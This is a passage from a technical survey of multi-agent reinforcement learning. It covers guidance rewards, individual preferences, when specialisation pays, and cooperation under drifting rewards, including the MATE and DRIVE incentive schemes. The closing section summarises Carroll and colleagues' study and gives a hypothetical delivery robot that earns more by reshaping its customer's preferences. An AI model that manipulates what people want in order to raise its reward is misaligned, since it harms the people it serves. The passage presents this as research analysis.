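
where hₜ is the history up to step t, T is the number of steps, and the histories are those that the agents produce when they follow R₁, …, Rₙ.

Whether different rewards help depends on the agents' weaknesses as well as the task. If the designer may also give every agent the team's reward (Rᵢ = R_O), the best guidance rewards do at least as well as the team's reward. They do better only if agents following the team's reward fall short of the best joint policy. A stricter test is whether learning guidance rewards helps more than spending the same computing time on planning.

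Liu and colleagues tested this with two agents that could not communicate. Each agent planned by simulating possible futures to a limited depth. It knew how the environment worked, but had to predict its teammate's actions from past behaviour. Each agent's guidance reward was the team's reward plus a coefficient times a novelty score. The score was near 0 for places the agent had just visited and near 1 for places it had not visited for a long time, so a positive coefficient encouraged the agent to explore and a negative one encouraged it to stay put. The agents adjusted their coefficients during the task to raise the team's reward.

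In the first environment, Food-Shelter, food appears at the end of one of five corridors, and a shelter has a 0.3 probability of breaking down at each step. The team earns a reward of 1 for each piece of food and receives a penalty while the shelter is broken. Ideally, one agent gathers food and the other stays to repair the shelter. In the second environment, Pursuit, two agents must trap a fleeing prey in a corner, and neither needs a special role.

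The study compared three arrangements over 5,000 steps of Food-Shelter and 10,000 of Pursuit:

| Rewards used for planning | Food-Shelter | Pursuit |
|---|---|---|
| The team's reward for both agents | Worst by far | Worst |
| One learned reward for both agents | Slightly below the best | Best |
| A separate learned reward for each agent | Best | Second |

Agents did better with learned rewards than with the team's reward at every limit on computing time per decision, so learning the rewards was worth the time. Learned rewards also gave better results with each of the seven models that the agents used to predict each other, including poor ones.

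In most of the 100 Food-Shelter runs with separate rewards, one agent learned a slightly positive coefficient and went looking for food, while the other learned a slightly negative one and stayed near the shelter. When the agents could also choose to stand still, the food gatherers did so far less often with separate learned rewards than with the team's reward (185 times rather than 1,113 with one planner setting, and 140 rather than 683 with another).

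But most of the improvement in Food-Shelter did not require the agents' rewards to differ. Two agents with the same learned reward did almost as well as two with separate rewards, and in Pursuit they did better. Replacing the team's reward with one that suited the agents' limitations seems to have mattered more than giving each agent its own. Separate rewards also became less useful for dividing the work as the agents planned further ahead, and at the greatest planning depth, agents with the team's reward specialised at least as much.

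### Mixing the shared goal with individual preferences

Agents may also have preferences of their own about how to do a shared task. In *Balancing Individual Preferences and Shared Objectives in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Ishan Durugkar, Elad Liebman and Peter Stone (2020) gave each agent a weighted mix of the shared reward and a reward for its own preference. These preferences concern how the agent itself does the task, unlike a credo, which sets how much weight an agent gives to other agents' rewards.

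Agents can provably reach an equilibrium that is best for the shared task even if their preferences do not fully agree with it. In experiments, agents trained on some mixes of the shared reward and their own preferences earned more of the shared reward than agents trained on the shared reward alone.

Provide/Take shows how both results are possible. Suppose each agent receives

(1 − w) × team reward + w × preference,

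where the team reward is the sum of the payoffs, and both agents have a preference of 1 for taking and 0 for providing. If one provides and the other takes, the provider gets 2(1 − w). By switching to taking, it would get w. It therefore keeps providing as long as w is at most 2/3, even though it would rather take. Above 2/3, both agents take and the team earns nothing.

Now suppose agent 1 prefers providing and agent 2 prefers taking. When each provides a third of the time, both actions earn the same team reward, so agents without preferences have no reason to take different roles. With these preferences, even a very small w leads agent 1 to provide and agent 2 to take, and the team's average reward rises from 2/3 to 2. The preferences help only because they happen to favor different roles. A designer who can choose the preferences needs to find ones that do this.

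### Matching preferences to agents

*Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to learn how much weight each agent should give to each objective. Its example is two cars arriving at a junction without traffic lights. If both cars put speed first, they may crash, and if both put safety first, they both wait. It would be better for one car to give more weight to speed and the other to safety.

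In the PCMA method, the team has one reward, such as 1 for winning a battle, and each agent also has several guiding objectives, such as dealing damage and avoiding it. Agent i has a list of weights pᵢ, one for each objective, that add up to 1. It maximises J + pᵢ·Jᵢ, where J is the expected team return and pᵢ·Jᵢ is the weighted sum of the agent's expected returns on its guiding objectives.

Wang and colleagues work out how much the team return rises when all N agents take one small learning step of size η. They show that, up to terms that become negligible for small steps, the increase is at least

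η Σ‖∇ᵢJ‖² + ηN p̄·b̄ + ηNκD.

The first term is the improvement from following the team's reward directly. In this term, ∇ᵢJ is the direction in which agent i can raise J fastest. The term can't be negative, but the agents can estimate it only roughly when the team is seldom rewarded.

The second term is the effect of the average preference. The list bᵢ gives, for each objective, how much the team gains when agent i takes a small step towards that objective. Bars denote averages over agents. This term is negative if the average preference moves the agents away from what the team needs.

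The third term is the gain from diversity. D is half the average squared distance between two agents' weights, counting every ordered pair and each agent with itself, so it is zero if all the agents have the same preference. The number κ comes from an assumption about how the preferences match the agents. For every agent whose weights differ from the average,

(pᵢ − p̄)·(bᵢ − b̄) ≥ κ‖pᵢ − p̄‖², with κ > 0.

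Under this assumption, an agent that gives unusual weight to an objective must also be unusually good at helping the team through that objective. Without it, the third term is η times the sum of the products on the left, which is negative if the agents' preferences are badly matched to their abilities. A designer can therefore use the theorem to see what kind of diversity helps, but it does not show that diversity helps in general.

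#### An exact example

An example in the paper's appendix shows how much the matching matters. Two agents each choose a number, and a fixed amount of random noise is added to each choice. Agent i can adjust only its average choice, μᵢ. The expected team return is

J = −3/2 − ¼(μ₁ − μ₂ − 1)² − ½(μ₁ + μ₂)².

The noise accounts for the −3/2. The team does best when the two averages are 1 apart and add up to zero, which means μ₁ = ½ and μ₂ = −½. Each agent also has two guiding objectives, one that rewards it for choosing numbers near 1 and one for choosing numbers near −1.

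The table shows where the agents settle under different preferences. The last row, for agents that ignore the guiding objectives, follows from the same formula.

| Rewards | Agent 1's weights on 1 and −1 | Agent 2's weights on 1 and −1 | μ₁, μ₂ | Team return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best shared preference | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | ¼, −¼ | −25/16 |
| Matched preferences | ¾, ¼ | ¼, ¾ | ½, −½ | −3/2 |
| Same preferences, swapped | ¼, ¾ | ¾, ¼ | 0, 0 | −7/4 |
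| Team reward only | none | none | ½, −½ | −3/2 |

With equal weights, the guiding objectives pull both agents towards 0, so they end up too close together. With weights of ¾ and ¼, agent 1's guiding objectives pull it towards ½, where the team needs it, and agent 2's pull it towards −½. Swapping the weights leaves the average preference and the amount of diversity unchanged, but each agent's preferences then cancel its reason to move to the correct side, so the team does worse than with a shared preference.

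The matched preferences do better than every shared preference but no better than the team's own reward, since agents that follow only that reward also reach −3/2. In this example, the guiding objectives create a problem for agents that share a preference, and the matched preferences avoid it.

The matched preferences make learning faster. Suppose the agents start with both averages at 0 and learn with a step size of 0.1. The gap between their current separation and the ideal one shrinks by 10 per cent at each step if they follow only the team's reward, and by 20 per cent with matched preferences. After ten steps, about 35 per cent of the original gap remains in the first case and 11 per cent in the second.

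#### Benchmarks and a simulated junction

In a realistic task, nobody knows in advance which preferences match which agents. PCMA therefore gives each agent a *planner*, a network that chooses preference weights based on the agent's current observations. The planner trains on the team's reward plus a small bonus for choosing weights that differ from the other agents' weights. A second network chooses the agent's actions and trains on the team's reward plus the weighted guiding objectives.

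Wang and colleagues compared PCMA with three standard training methods in particle games, drone tasks, a walking task and StarCraft battles. For the six tasks with a success rate, these were the averages over three training runs:

| Task | Best standard method | PCMA |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative Spread: two agents cover two landmarks | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Safe Predator-Prey: four agents chase two prey | 0.91 | 0.96 |
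| Catch: four drones catch a target | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| StarCraft, 3m | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| StarCraft, 2s3z | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| StarCraft, 8m | 0.80 | 0.87 |

PCMA did at least as well as the standard methods in every task, but some of the gaps are small given that there were only three runs. In the 8m battle, for example, the standard deviation of the best standard method was 0.16, more than twice the gap between it and PCMA. The result is clearest in Cooperative Spread, where the two agents learned to weight different landmarks and so no longer crowded around the same one.

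In the same task, Wang and colleagues tried giving the agents random preferences, and making them use the average of their preferences. They conclude from the comparison that the planner learns useful roles rather than just adding variety. The largest diversity bonus they tried slowed learning, and giving the guiding objectives too much weight made it unstable.

The standard methods all received the guiding objectives with equal weights, so the benchmarks, like the example, compare individual preferences with a shared one. They don't show how PCMA compares with agents that train only on the team's reward. Such agents might do badly in these tasks because the team's reward is sparse, but that is a separate reason for using guiding objectives.

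Wang and colleagues also tested the junction from their opening example in a driving simulator, without the planner. Cars from the north and east started with weights of 0.6 on efficiency and 0.4 on safety, and cars from the south and west started with the reverse. The cars could adjust these weights during training and had no built-in rules for giving way or avoiding collisions.

The benefit here was less clear. Without an incentive to keep the two groups' preferences apart, 69.6 per cent of cars completed their routes and 30.4 per cent crashed, compared with 68.6 and 31.4 per cent for the same learning algorithm without preferences. With the incentive, 23.3 per cent crashed, compared with 32.1 per cent for the standard algorithm. But roughly 9 per cent neither crashed nor finished, so about the same share completed their routes in both cases, and the number doing so per hour was 29 per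 cent lower with the incentive. More distinct preferences seem to have made the cars more cautious rather than helping them take turns smoothly.

### Adjusting preferences by their effect on the team

PCMA rewards its planner for diversity as well as team results. Xia and Herrmann (2026), in *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, adjust agents' preferences only by their effect on the team. Their agents have two objectives, completing a task and saving energy. The designer sets the team's weight on each, such as 35 per cent for the task and 65 per cent for energy. In the simpler of the method's two versions, each agent starts at or near these weights and can then learn different ones for its own training.

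Learning proceeds in a loop:

1. For each objective, the method estimates how much an agent's action helped the team, compared with the average result of the other actions it might have taken.
2. The agent combines these estimates using its own weights, and updates its policy.
3. The agents act with their new policies, and the method evaluates the results using the team's weights.
4. The method calculates how a small change in each agent's weights would have changed the update, and moves the weights in the direction that would have helped the team more.

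The first step resembles a difference reward, except that it uses the agent's average behaviour instead of a fixed default. The last step uses a *meta-gradient*, which measures how a setting of the learning process affects later performance.

In the simpler version, each agent has one set of weights at a time. In the other version, an agent's weights can change from step to step, so it might focus first on reaching a position and then on saving energy.

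Xia and Herrmann tested both versions on four small tasks with two or three agents, training each method three times. They scored each method by *hypervolume*, where higher is better. For two objectives, hypervolume is the area of all outcomes, down to a fixed reference point, that at least one of the method's learned policies matches or beats.

| Task | Best method based on PPO | Credit estimates, team's weights | Credit estimates, individual changing weights |
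|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 1,512 | 1,570 | 1,595 |
| Formation | 1,975 | 2,179 | 2,196 |
| Line | 1,697 | 1,959 | 1,966 |
| Reference | 2,413 | 2,567 | 2,587 |

The middle method scored 4 to 15 per cent more than the best version of PPO, a standard learning algorithm, although the two also differ in other ways, such as their network designs. Individual weights then added between 0.4 and 1.6 per cent. In every task but Spread, this gain was similar to or smaller than the variation between runs.

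Xia and Herrmann suggest that Spread benefited the most because its agents must keep adjusting their positions to one another, whereas Formation and Line require simpler coordination. Their figures show that the agents' weights diverge during training. But once agents know what they contributed, letting them weigh the objectives differently seems to add little in these tasks.

### When does a task need different behaviour?

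Individual rewards can help agents specialise only if the task rewards specialisation. In *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, Michael Amir, Matteo Bettini and Amanda Prorok derive a test for whether a task does. Each agent divides one unit of effort among several tasks. An *inner* rule combines the agents' efforts on each task into a score for that task, and an *outer* rule combines the scores into one team reward. The *heterogeneity gain* is the best team reward the agents can get when they may divide their effort differently, minus the best they can get when they must all divide it the same way.

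Suppose two robots have to search two rooms. The score for a room is the higher of the two robots' efforts there, because a second, less thorough search adds nothing. The team's reward is the lower of the two room scores, because the owner needs both rooms searched.

If both robots put a share c of their effort into room A and 1 − c into room B, the scores are c and 1 − c. The lower score is highest when c = ½, where it equals ½. If one robot instead puts all its effort into room A and the other into room B, both scores are 1, and so is the reward. The heterogeneity gain is 1 − ½ = ½.

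Other ways of combining effort give different results for two agents and two tasks:

| Score for each task | Team reward | Best with the same division | Best with different divisions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher effort | Lower score | ½ | 1 | ½ |
| Higher effort | Average score | ½ | 1 | ½ |
| Higher effort | Higher score | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average effort | Lower score | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Lower effort | Lower score | ½ | ½ | 0 |

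In the third row, the owner needs only one room searched, so both robots can go to the same one. In the fourth, the robots' efforts add up, and it makes no difference who does what. In the last, the result of a task is limited by whoever puts in the least effort, as when two people carry a table, so the agents have to work together.

The general test depends on the *curvature* of the two rules. An inner rule is *Schur-convex* if making the agents' efforts on a task more unequal, while keeping their total the same, never lowers the score, and *Schur-concave* if it never raises the score. For example, the sum of the squares of two efforts is Schur-convex. Efforts of 1 and 0 score 1, while two efforts of ½ score ½. The sum of their square roots is Schur-concave. Efforts of 1 and 0 still score 1, but two efforts of ½ score about 1.41.

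Amir and colleagues prove that if the inner rule is Schur-concave, there is no heterogeneity gain. If the inner rule is strictly Schur-convex (more inequality always raises the score) and every increase in a task's score raises the team's reward, there is a gain, except possibly when a uniform team can do its best only by putting all its effort into a single task.

The outer rule has the opposite effect. If it favours unequal scores, the team may do best by concentrating on one task, and agents can do that while behaving identically. The proof assumes that the task scores add up to the same total however the agents divide their effort.

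Whether a team benefits from its members acting differently depends on the game. In a team version of Colonel Blotto, several commanders divide troops among battlefields against a fixed opponent. Only the total number of troops on each battlefield matters, so the commanders gain nothing by using different plans. In level-based foraging, agents on a grid collect items, and one agent can pick up some of them alone. The agents can collect several of these items at once if they spread out, but only one at a time if they all go to the same item.

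These calculations assume that an agent can divide its effort as finely as it likes. If each agent has to put all its effort into one task, specialisation can also help when efforts simply add up. In the fourth row of the table, two identical agents would have to choose the same task, so the other task would score 0. If they chose different tasks, both tasks would score ½, so the gain would be ½ rather than 0.

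#### Testing the prediction

Amir and colleagues first tested these predictions in one-step games with four agents and four tasks. They compared agents that shared one neural network with agents that each had their own. Over nine training runs, the learned gains matched the predicted gains. For example, with the highest effort as the inner rule and the lowest score as the outer rule, the predicted gain is ¾ when agents can divide their effort and 1 when they can't.

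They then used the same rules in games where agents had to move around. In one, agents earned reward for getting close to goals. Separate networks helped only when the score for each goal depended on the closest agent and the team's reward was the lowest or the average score. These are the two cases where the theory predicts a gain for divisible effort. The gains differed in size from those in the one-step games because agents need time to reach a goal. The theory also predicted where separate networks would help in a game of tag, with two learning agents chasing two others, and in a football drill.

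In another experiment, an algorithm searched for the reward rule that made separate networks most useful. It started from rules that averaged or added up efforts and scores. Over 13 training runs, it moved the inner rule towards favouring unequal efforts and the outer rule towards favouring equal scores, as the theory predicts.

But agents don't always need separate networks to behave differently. When agents that shared a network could observe one another more fully, they began to take different roles, and separate networks no longer had an advantage. This is possible because one rule can send agents to different places. For example, two robots that both follow the rule "go to the nearest goal unless another robot is closer to it" will often choose different goals. Better sensors may therefore help a team divide its work without any change to its policies or rewards.

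#### Different behaviour does not require different rewards

In all of these experiments, every agent received the same team reward. The curvature test shows when a team benefits from different behaviour, but not whether its members should have different rewards. In the room-search example, the robots share a reward of 1 for splitting up and at most ½ for behaving identically, so the shared reward already favours splitting up. Separate rewards would help only if the robots had trouble learning to do so.

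Cooperative Spread, where PCMA did best against the standard methods, has the structure that the test identifies. One agent is enough for each landmark, and both landmarks need an agent, so it is unsurprising that agents with different preferences did well there. It is still unclear how much of this advantage agents with the same reward could get by observing each other better.

Food-Shelter, a task that needs two roles, allows a cleaner comparison because Liu and colleagues' agents always planned separately, whichever rewards they had. The team did only slightly better with different rewards than with the best shared reward the agents could learn.

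## Does cooperation survive when rewards drift?

Drifting rewards threaten cooperation in two ways. They can turn a game that rewards cooperation into one that doesn't. They can also disrupt a mechanism that keeps selfish agents cooperating, even if the underlying game stays the same.

### Changing the numbers and changing the game

Game theorists label the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma T, R, P and S. An agent gets T for defecting against a cooperator, R if both cooperate, P if both defect and S for cooperating with a defector. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma if T > R > P > S. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, use the payoffs 0, −1, −2 and −3. If all four triple, the game changes as follows:

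| Agent 1 / Agent 2 | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −1, −1 → −3, −3 | −3, 0 → −9, 0 |
| Defect | 0, −3 → 0, −9 | −2, −2 → −6, −6 |

Defecting now gains an agent 3 instead of 1, but the order of the payoffs is the same, so this drift preserves the game's strategic structure. Adding a constant to every payoff preserves it too. Duvocelle, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2018) point out in *Multi-agent online learning in time-varying games* that the equilibria stay the same even if the constant differs between players.

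In the next table, only the payoff for defecting against a cooperator changes, from −1.5 to 0:

| Agent 1 / Agent 2 | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −1, −1 | −3, −1.5 → −3, 0 |
| Defect | −1.5, −3 → 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Reward drift can turn a Stag Hunt, where neither agent gains by abandoning mutual cooperation, into a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each agent gains by defecting alone. For example, if the payoff for defecting against a cooperator starts 0.5 below the payoff for mutual cooperation and rises by 0.01 per round, mutual cooperation remains an equilibrium for 50 rounds and then stops being one. The reverse drift can make cooperation possible.

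### Keeping up with a moving equilibrium

If an equilibrium moves slowly and smoothly, learning agents can stay close to it. Wang and colleagues, whose PCMA method lets agents adjust their preferences during training, work out how close. They make two assumptions:

- Each learning step reduces the distance to the current equilibrium to at most ρ times its previous value, where ρ is less than 1.
- When the agents' preferences move, the equilibrium moves at most C times as far.

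Let eₜ be the distance between the agents' policies and the current equilibrium at step t, and let pₜ be the list of all their preference weights. Then

eₜ₊₁ ≤ ρeₜ + C‖pₜ₊₁ − pₜ‖.

If preferences move by less than δ per step, the error in the long run is at most Cδ/(1 − ρ).

Suppose ρ = 0.9, C = 2 and δ = 0.01. Each step removes at least 10 per cent of the error, and drift adds at most 0.02. These effects balance when the error is 0.02/0.1 = 0.2. If the error starts at 1, the bound is about 0.48 after 10 steps and 0.20 after 50. If learning is slower, with ρ = 0.99, the long-run bound rises from 0.2 to 2.

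The bound can be much tighter in a specific game. In the earlier example where two agents each choose a number, C is about 0.71, and a learning rate of 0.1 gives ρ = 0.8. With the same drift, the long-run error is then at most about 0.035.

The bound holds only near a strict local equilibrium, where each agent would lose by changing its policy slightly. It can fail in several ways:

- A sudden change in preferences can leave the agents too far from the new equilibrium for learning to pull them back.
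- The equilibrium can disappear, as mutual cooperation does when a Stag Hunt becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma.
- Learning may never approach the equilibrium at all. Some learning algorithms circle an equilibrium forever, even in a fixed game, so no ρ below 1 exists.

Agents can also track an equilibrium closely without cooperating much. Suppose two agents contribute x₁ and x₂ to a shared good, and agent i earns k(x₁ + x₂) − xᵢ². Selfish agents each contribute k/2 and earn ¾k², but each would earn k² if both contributed k. If k drifts slowly, selfish learners will adjust their contributions to match and keep earning about 75 per cent of what they could earn by cooperating.

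### Guarantees for games that keep changing

Other results drop the assumption that learning always shrinks the error by a fixed factor, and instead concern *no-regret* algorithms. An agent's regret is what its best fixed action would have earned minus what it actually earned. With a no-regret algorithm, the average regret per round falls to zero.

Duvocelle and colleagues study agents that choose from a continuous range of actions. Each agent receives only a noisy signal of how a small change in its own action would affect its reward. It doesn't see the others' actions or rewards, or know how the game is changing.

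Their main results require a *monotone* game. Let v(x) list how fast each agent's reward rises with its own action when the joint action is x. The game is strongly monotone if, for some α > 0 and all joint actions x and x′,

(v(x′) − v(x))·(x′ − x) ≤ −α‖x′ − x‖².

A strongly monotone game has only one equilibrium. The contribution game is strongly monotone with α = 2, because agent i's entry in v is k − 2xᵢ.

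If the changing games converge to a strictly monotone game, and the learning steps shrink at a suitable rate, the agents' actions converge to that game's equilibrium with probability 1. If the games never settle, the outcome depends on the equilibrium's total movement. When this movement grows no faster than Nʳ over N rounds, with r below 1, the average squared distance between the agents' actions and the current equilibrium falls at least as fast as N to the power −(1 − r)/3.

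The guaranteed error can shrink slowly. If r = ½, halving it takes 64 times as many rounds. If the equilibrium keeps drifting at a steady speed, r = 1 and the guarantee no longer improves with time. This fits Wang and colleagues' result that steady drift leaves a constant error.

Measuring how far an equilibrium moves can exaggerate how hard it is for agents to adapt to changing rewards. Suppose an agent has two actions, and the better one changes every round, but their rewards differ by only 0.001. The exact equilibrium switches every round, yet an agent that always chooses the same action loses almost nothing. *On the Convergence of No-Regret Learning Dynamics in Time-Varying Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2023) therefore measures the movement of approximate equilibria, which can be arbitrarily smaller than that of exact equilibria.

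The analysis starts with two-player zero-sum games in which both agents use optimistic gradient descent, a method that updates strategies as if the next round will resemble the last. The *equilibrium gap* in each round is the most that either agent could gain by switching strategies. The average gap falls to zero if the total change in the approximate equilibria and the payoffs grows slowly enough.

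Anagnostides and colleagues prove a similar result for potential games, in which one function Φ tracks the effect of every change by a single agent. Ordinary gradient descent is enough here, and the sum of the squared gaps is at most a constant times

Φₘₐₓ + the total change in Φ from round to round,

where Φₘₐₓ is a bound on the size of Φ. This covers the robots choosing between two aisles. It also covers the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the guarantee means that selfish agents will keep defecting as the payoffs drift.

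Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee that agents stay near a Nash equilibrium in general games, even if the game never changes. Anagnostides and colleagues instead track *correlated equilibria*, in which a mediator recommends an action to each agent and no agent gains by ignoring its recommendation. The coin toss in the concert game works this way. But their method needs an extra learning agent to act as the mediator, so it is less suitable for agents with nobody to coordinate them.

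### Why temporary drift can do lasting damage

A game can have several equilibria, and agents may end up near the wrong one. *The Price of Paranoia* (2026) studies this risk in a repeated Stag Hunt where the rewards are fixed but the partner's behaviour drifts. If an agent's probability of cooperating falls below a threshold, ordinary gradient learning doesn't bring cooperation back. The paper's goal is therefore a learning rule that makes cooperation harder to lose.

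Drifting rewards could have the same effect. Suppose two agents earn 4 each if both hunt a stag. An agent that hunts a stag alone earns 0, and hunting a hare always earns 3. Hunting the stag is worthwhile only if the partner is more than 75 per cent likely to hunt it too.

Suppose both agents hunt the stag 90 per cent of the time, and the reward for a hare rises to 3.8. The threshold rises to 95 per cent, so both start learning to hunt hares. If the reward returns to 3 when they are hunting the stag only 50 per cent of the time, they are below the original threshold, so they keep shifting towards hares and cooperation does not recover.

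### Tokens of a fixed size

Selfish agents can sometimes cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma by rewarding or penalising each other, which researchers call *peer incentivisation*. Thomy Phan and colleagues introduced one such method, Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange (MATE), in 2022. Agents exchange tokens worth a fixed amount x, which changes the payoffs as follows:

| Agent 1 / Agent 2 | Cooperate | Defect |
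|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R + 2x, R + 2x | S + x, T − x |
| Defect | T − x, S + x | P, P |

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting against a cooperator if R + 2x ≥ T − x, and against a defector if S + x ≥ P. Both hold if

x ≥ max{P − S, (T − R)/3}.

With payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3, the token must be at least max{1, ⅓} = 1. Tripling the payoffs to 0, −3, −6 and −9 raises this minimum to max{3, 1} = 3. If the token stays at 1, an agent facing a defector gets −8 for cooperating and −6 for defecting, so mutual defection is an equilibrium again.

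Learning algorithms often *normalise* returns by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. This makes ordinary selfish learners insensitive to rescaling, although they still defect. Altmann and colleagues explain that normalising doesn't help with tokens, because rescaling the environment's rewards changes the token's size relative to them. Adding a constant to every payoff doesn't change the required token, but designers may still need to retune it in practice.

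### Exchanging differences in reward

Altmann and colleagues propose a method called DRIVE (Dynamic Reward Incentives for Variable Exchange), whose incentives grow and shrink with the rewards. It works in three steps:

1. An agent that does at least as well as it expected sends its latest reward to its neighbours as a request.
2. Each neighbour subtracts this number from its own average reward in the current stage of training, called an epoch, and sends back the difference.
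3. The requester adds the difference to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts it from its own. An agent with several neighbours uses the lowest difference.

Suppose agent 1 keeps defecting and agent 2 keeps cooperating. Agent 1 gets 0 and sends that number. Agent 2 has been averaging −3, so it replies with −3 − 0 = −3. Agent 1's reward falls to −3, and agent 2's rises to 0. If both cooperate or both defect, the difference is zero and nothing changes. DRIVE therefore swaps T and S:

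| Agent 1 / Agent 2 | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −1, −1 | 0, −3 |
| Defect | −3, 0 | −2, −2 |

Cooperating now earns −1 against a cooperator, where defecting would earn −3, and 0 against a defector, where defecting would earn −2. Cooperating is therefore dominant, and it remains so if all payoffs triple, because its advantage over defecting triples too.

However, the full swap requires sustained defection. A lone defector receives its victim's *average* reward. If two agents cooperate for nine rounds and one defects in the tenth, the victim's average is −1.2, so the defector gets −1.2, barely worse than the −1 it would have earned by cooperating. Altmann and colleagues use the average to prevent one unlucky round from leading to a large penalty, but this also means the penalty for occasional defection is small.

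In larger groups, using the lowest difference means that a defector's penalty depends on its most exploited neighbour. The penalty therefore doesn't shrink as more agents join, as it could if they averaged their responses.

### Four kinds of drift

Altmann and colleagues tested DRIVE in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the Coin Game with two and four agents, and Harvest with 12 agents. They ran each method 20 times for 4,000 epochs of ten episodes each. Without drift, DRIVE and MATE did best in the larger games, with DRIVE slightly ahead in the four-agent Coin Game and MATE slightly ahead in Harvest.

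They then changed the rewards between epochs in four ways. In the formulas, u is the original reward and m is the epoch.

| Schedule | New reward | Factor multiplying u |
|---|---|---|
| Linear increase | u(1 + 0.001m) | Rises from 1 to 5 |
| Exponential decay | u·exp(−0.001m) | Falls from 1 to about 0.02 |
| Stepwise increase | u(10 + 0.001m, with 0.001m rounded down) | Starts at 10 and rises by 1 every 1,000 epochs |
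| Damped wave | 0.001 + u(1 − m/4000)cos²(0.002m) | Swings between 0 and a shrinking peak |

The linear increase might represent growing demand, and the decay might represent a worn sensor. The steps resemble a move from simulation to reality, and the wave resembles irregular human feedback.

The first three schedules did not significantly affect DRIVE's cooperation. Under the wave, cooperation dipped when the factor came close to zero, because all outcomes then earned nearly the same reward. It recovered soon afterwards.

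MATE, with its token fixed at 1, kept its level of cooperation only in Harvest under the linear increase. In every other case it did significantly worse than without drift, and sometimes worse than ordinary selfish learning. The token formula partly explains this pattern. The table uses the payoffs that Altmann and colleagues give for two-agent versions of each game.

| Game | Token needed originally | End of linear increase | Start of stepwise increase | End of decay |
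|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 | 5 | 10 | 0.02 |
| Coin Game | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 0.01 |
| Harvest | 0.2 | 1 | 2 | 0.004 |

In Harvest, the linear increase raises the required token to 1 only at the end, which fits MATE's success under that increase. But a token of 1 is always large enough under the decay, and MATE still failed. The short version of the paper suggests that tokens can become too strong when rewards shrink, though this doesn't follow from the payoff table, where cooperation remains dominant. MATE may have failed because of how the agents learn rather than because of their incentives.

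The experiments also included LIO, whose agents learn what incentives to give one another. LIO continued to do well in the four-agent Coin Game but deteriorated elsewhere. One likely reason is that the experimenters capped the incentives, at 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Under the stepwise increase, an agent gains at least 10 per round by defecting against a cooperator, so no incentive within the cap can offset that gain.

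The comparison with inequity aversion reveals less about drift. Inequity aversion penalizes an agent for being ahead by a weight β times the gap in rewards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, β must be at least ⅓ to remove the gain from defecting against a cooperator, and rescaling the rewards doesn't change this threshold because the gap scales with them. Altmann and colleagues set β to 0.05, which is too low even with the original payoffs. A better-tuned version might therefore cope well with this kind of drift.

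### What DRIVE takes for granted

All four schedules preserve the dilemma, except when the wave briefly removes it. Altmann and colleagues' proofs likewise cover only changes of the form cu + b, with c above zero. They don't cover, for example, a sensor that can't register rewards above a certain level. If that level were −1, the agents would also record a reward of 0 as −1 and would see no gain from defecting against a cooperator.

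DRIVE also relies on agents to report truthfully. A defector that sends no request keeps its payoff of 0, and its victim is left with −3. Altmann and colleagues argue that such an agent gains no stable advantage because it misses out on the exchange. But in their table of outcomes, it gets the highest payoff in the game, and it can still receive compensation by responding to others' requests. A selfish developer would therefore have good reason to switch off requests. False responses could also lead to penalties for agents that did nothing wrong.

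Larger groups can tolerate some dishonesty. A defector that follows the protocol still faces a penalty if at least one of the neighbours it exploits responds truthfully. However, the protocol cannot penalise a defector that stays silent.

Another restriction is that every agent's rewards change by the same formula at the same time. In practice, rewards may drift separately, for example when one robot's sensor wears out before another's. No published experiment seems to have tested peer incentives under separate drift. The theories of equilibrium tracking allow for it. PCMA's agents also have preferences that change separately during training, but PCMA adjusts those preferences to help the team.

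A calculation suggests that DRIVE could have trouble when agents' rewards drift separately. Suppose all of agent 2's rewards rise by 5 while agent 1's stay the same. The dilemma is unchanged, but mutual cooperation now gives agent 1 a reward of −1 and agent 2 a reward of 4. DRIVE compares these rewards directly, so it treats agent 2 as an exploiter.

The effect depends on who sends a request. If only agent 2 does, the agents swap rewards and agent 2 gets −1. Persistent defection would earn it −3, so it has reason to keep cooperating. If both send requests, agent 2 loses reward twice and gets −6, so it would do better to defect. Demir and colleagues found a similar problem with fairness penalties when agents had unequal stakes.

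### When agents change each other's rewards

Agents' own actions may also cause rewards to drift. Duvocelle and colleagues allow each new game to depend on the agents' earlier actions, but they measure only how close the agents are to the current game's equilibrium. An agent that plans ahead may care more about which game comes next than about reaching that equilibrium.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Micah Carroll et al., 2024) models an AI system that serves a person whose preferences can change, partly because of what the system does. If the system learns to maximise the person's satisfaction over time, it may have an incentive to change what the person wants.

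Suppose a delivery robot's reward is its customer's satisfaction. The customer wants evening deliveries, which the robot can manage on half of days, for an average reward of 0.5 per day. If it delivers in the morning instead, it earns nothing for ten days. The customer then gets used to morning deliveries and is satisfied every day, for a reward of 1 per day. Over 30 days, the robot earns 15 by delivering in the evening and 20 by delivering in the morning, so it does better by changing the customer's preference.

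Over 15 days, evenings earn 7.5 and mornings only 5, so a shorter planning horizon removes the incentive in this example. Carroll and colleagues find that shortening the horizon can help in general, but only partly. A robot that plans only 15 days ahead will also skip useful work whose benefits take longer to arrive.

It is also unclear how to judge the result, because the morning deliveries are worth nothing under the customer's original preference but ideal under the later one. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to define what the system should optimise when preferences change, and find that each either permits unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious.

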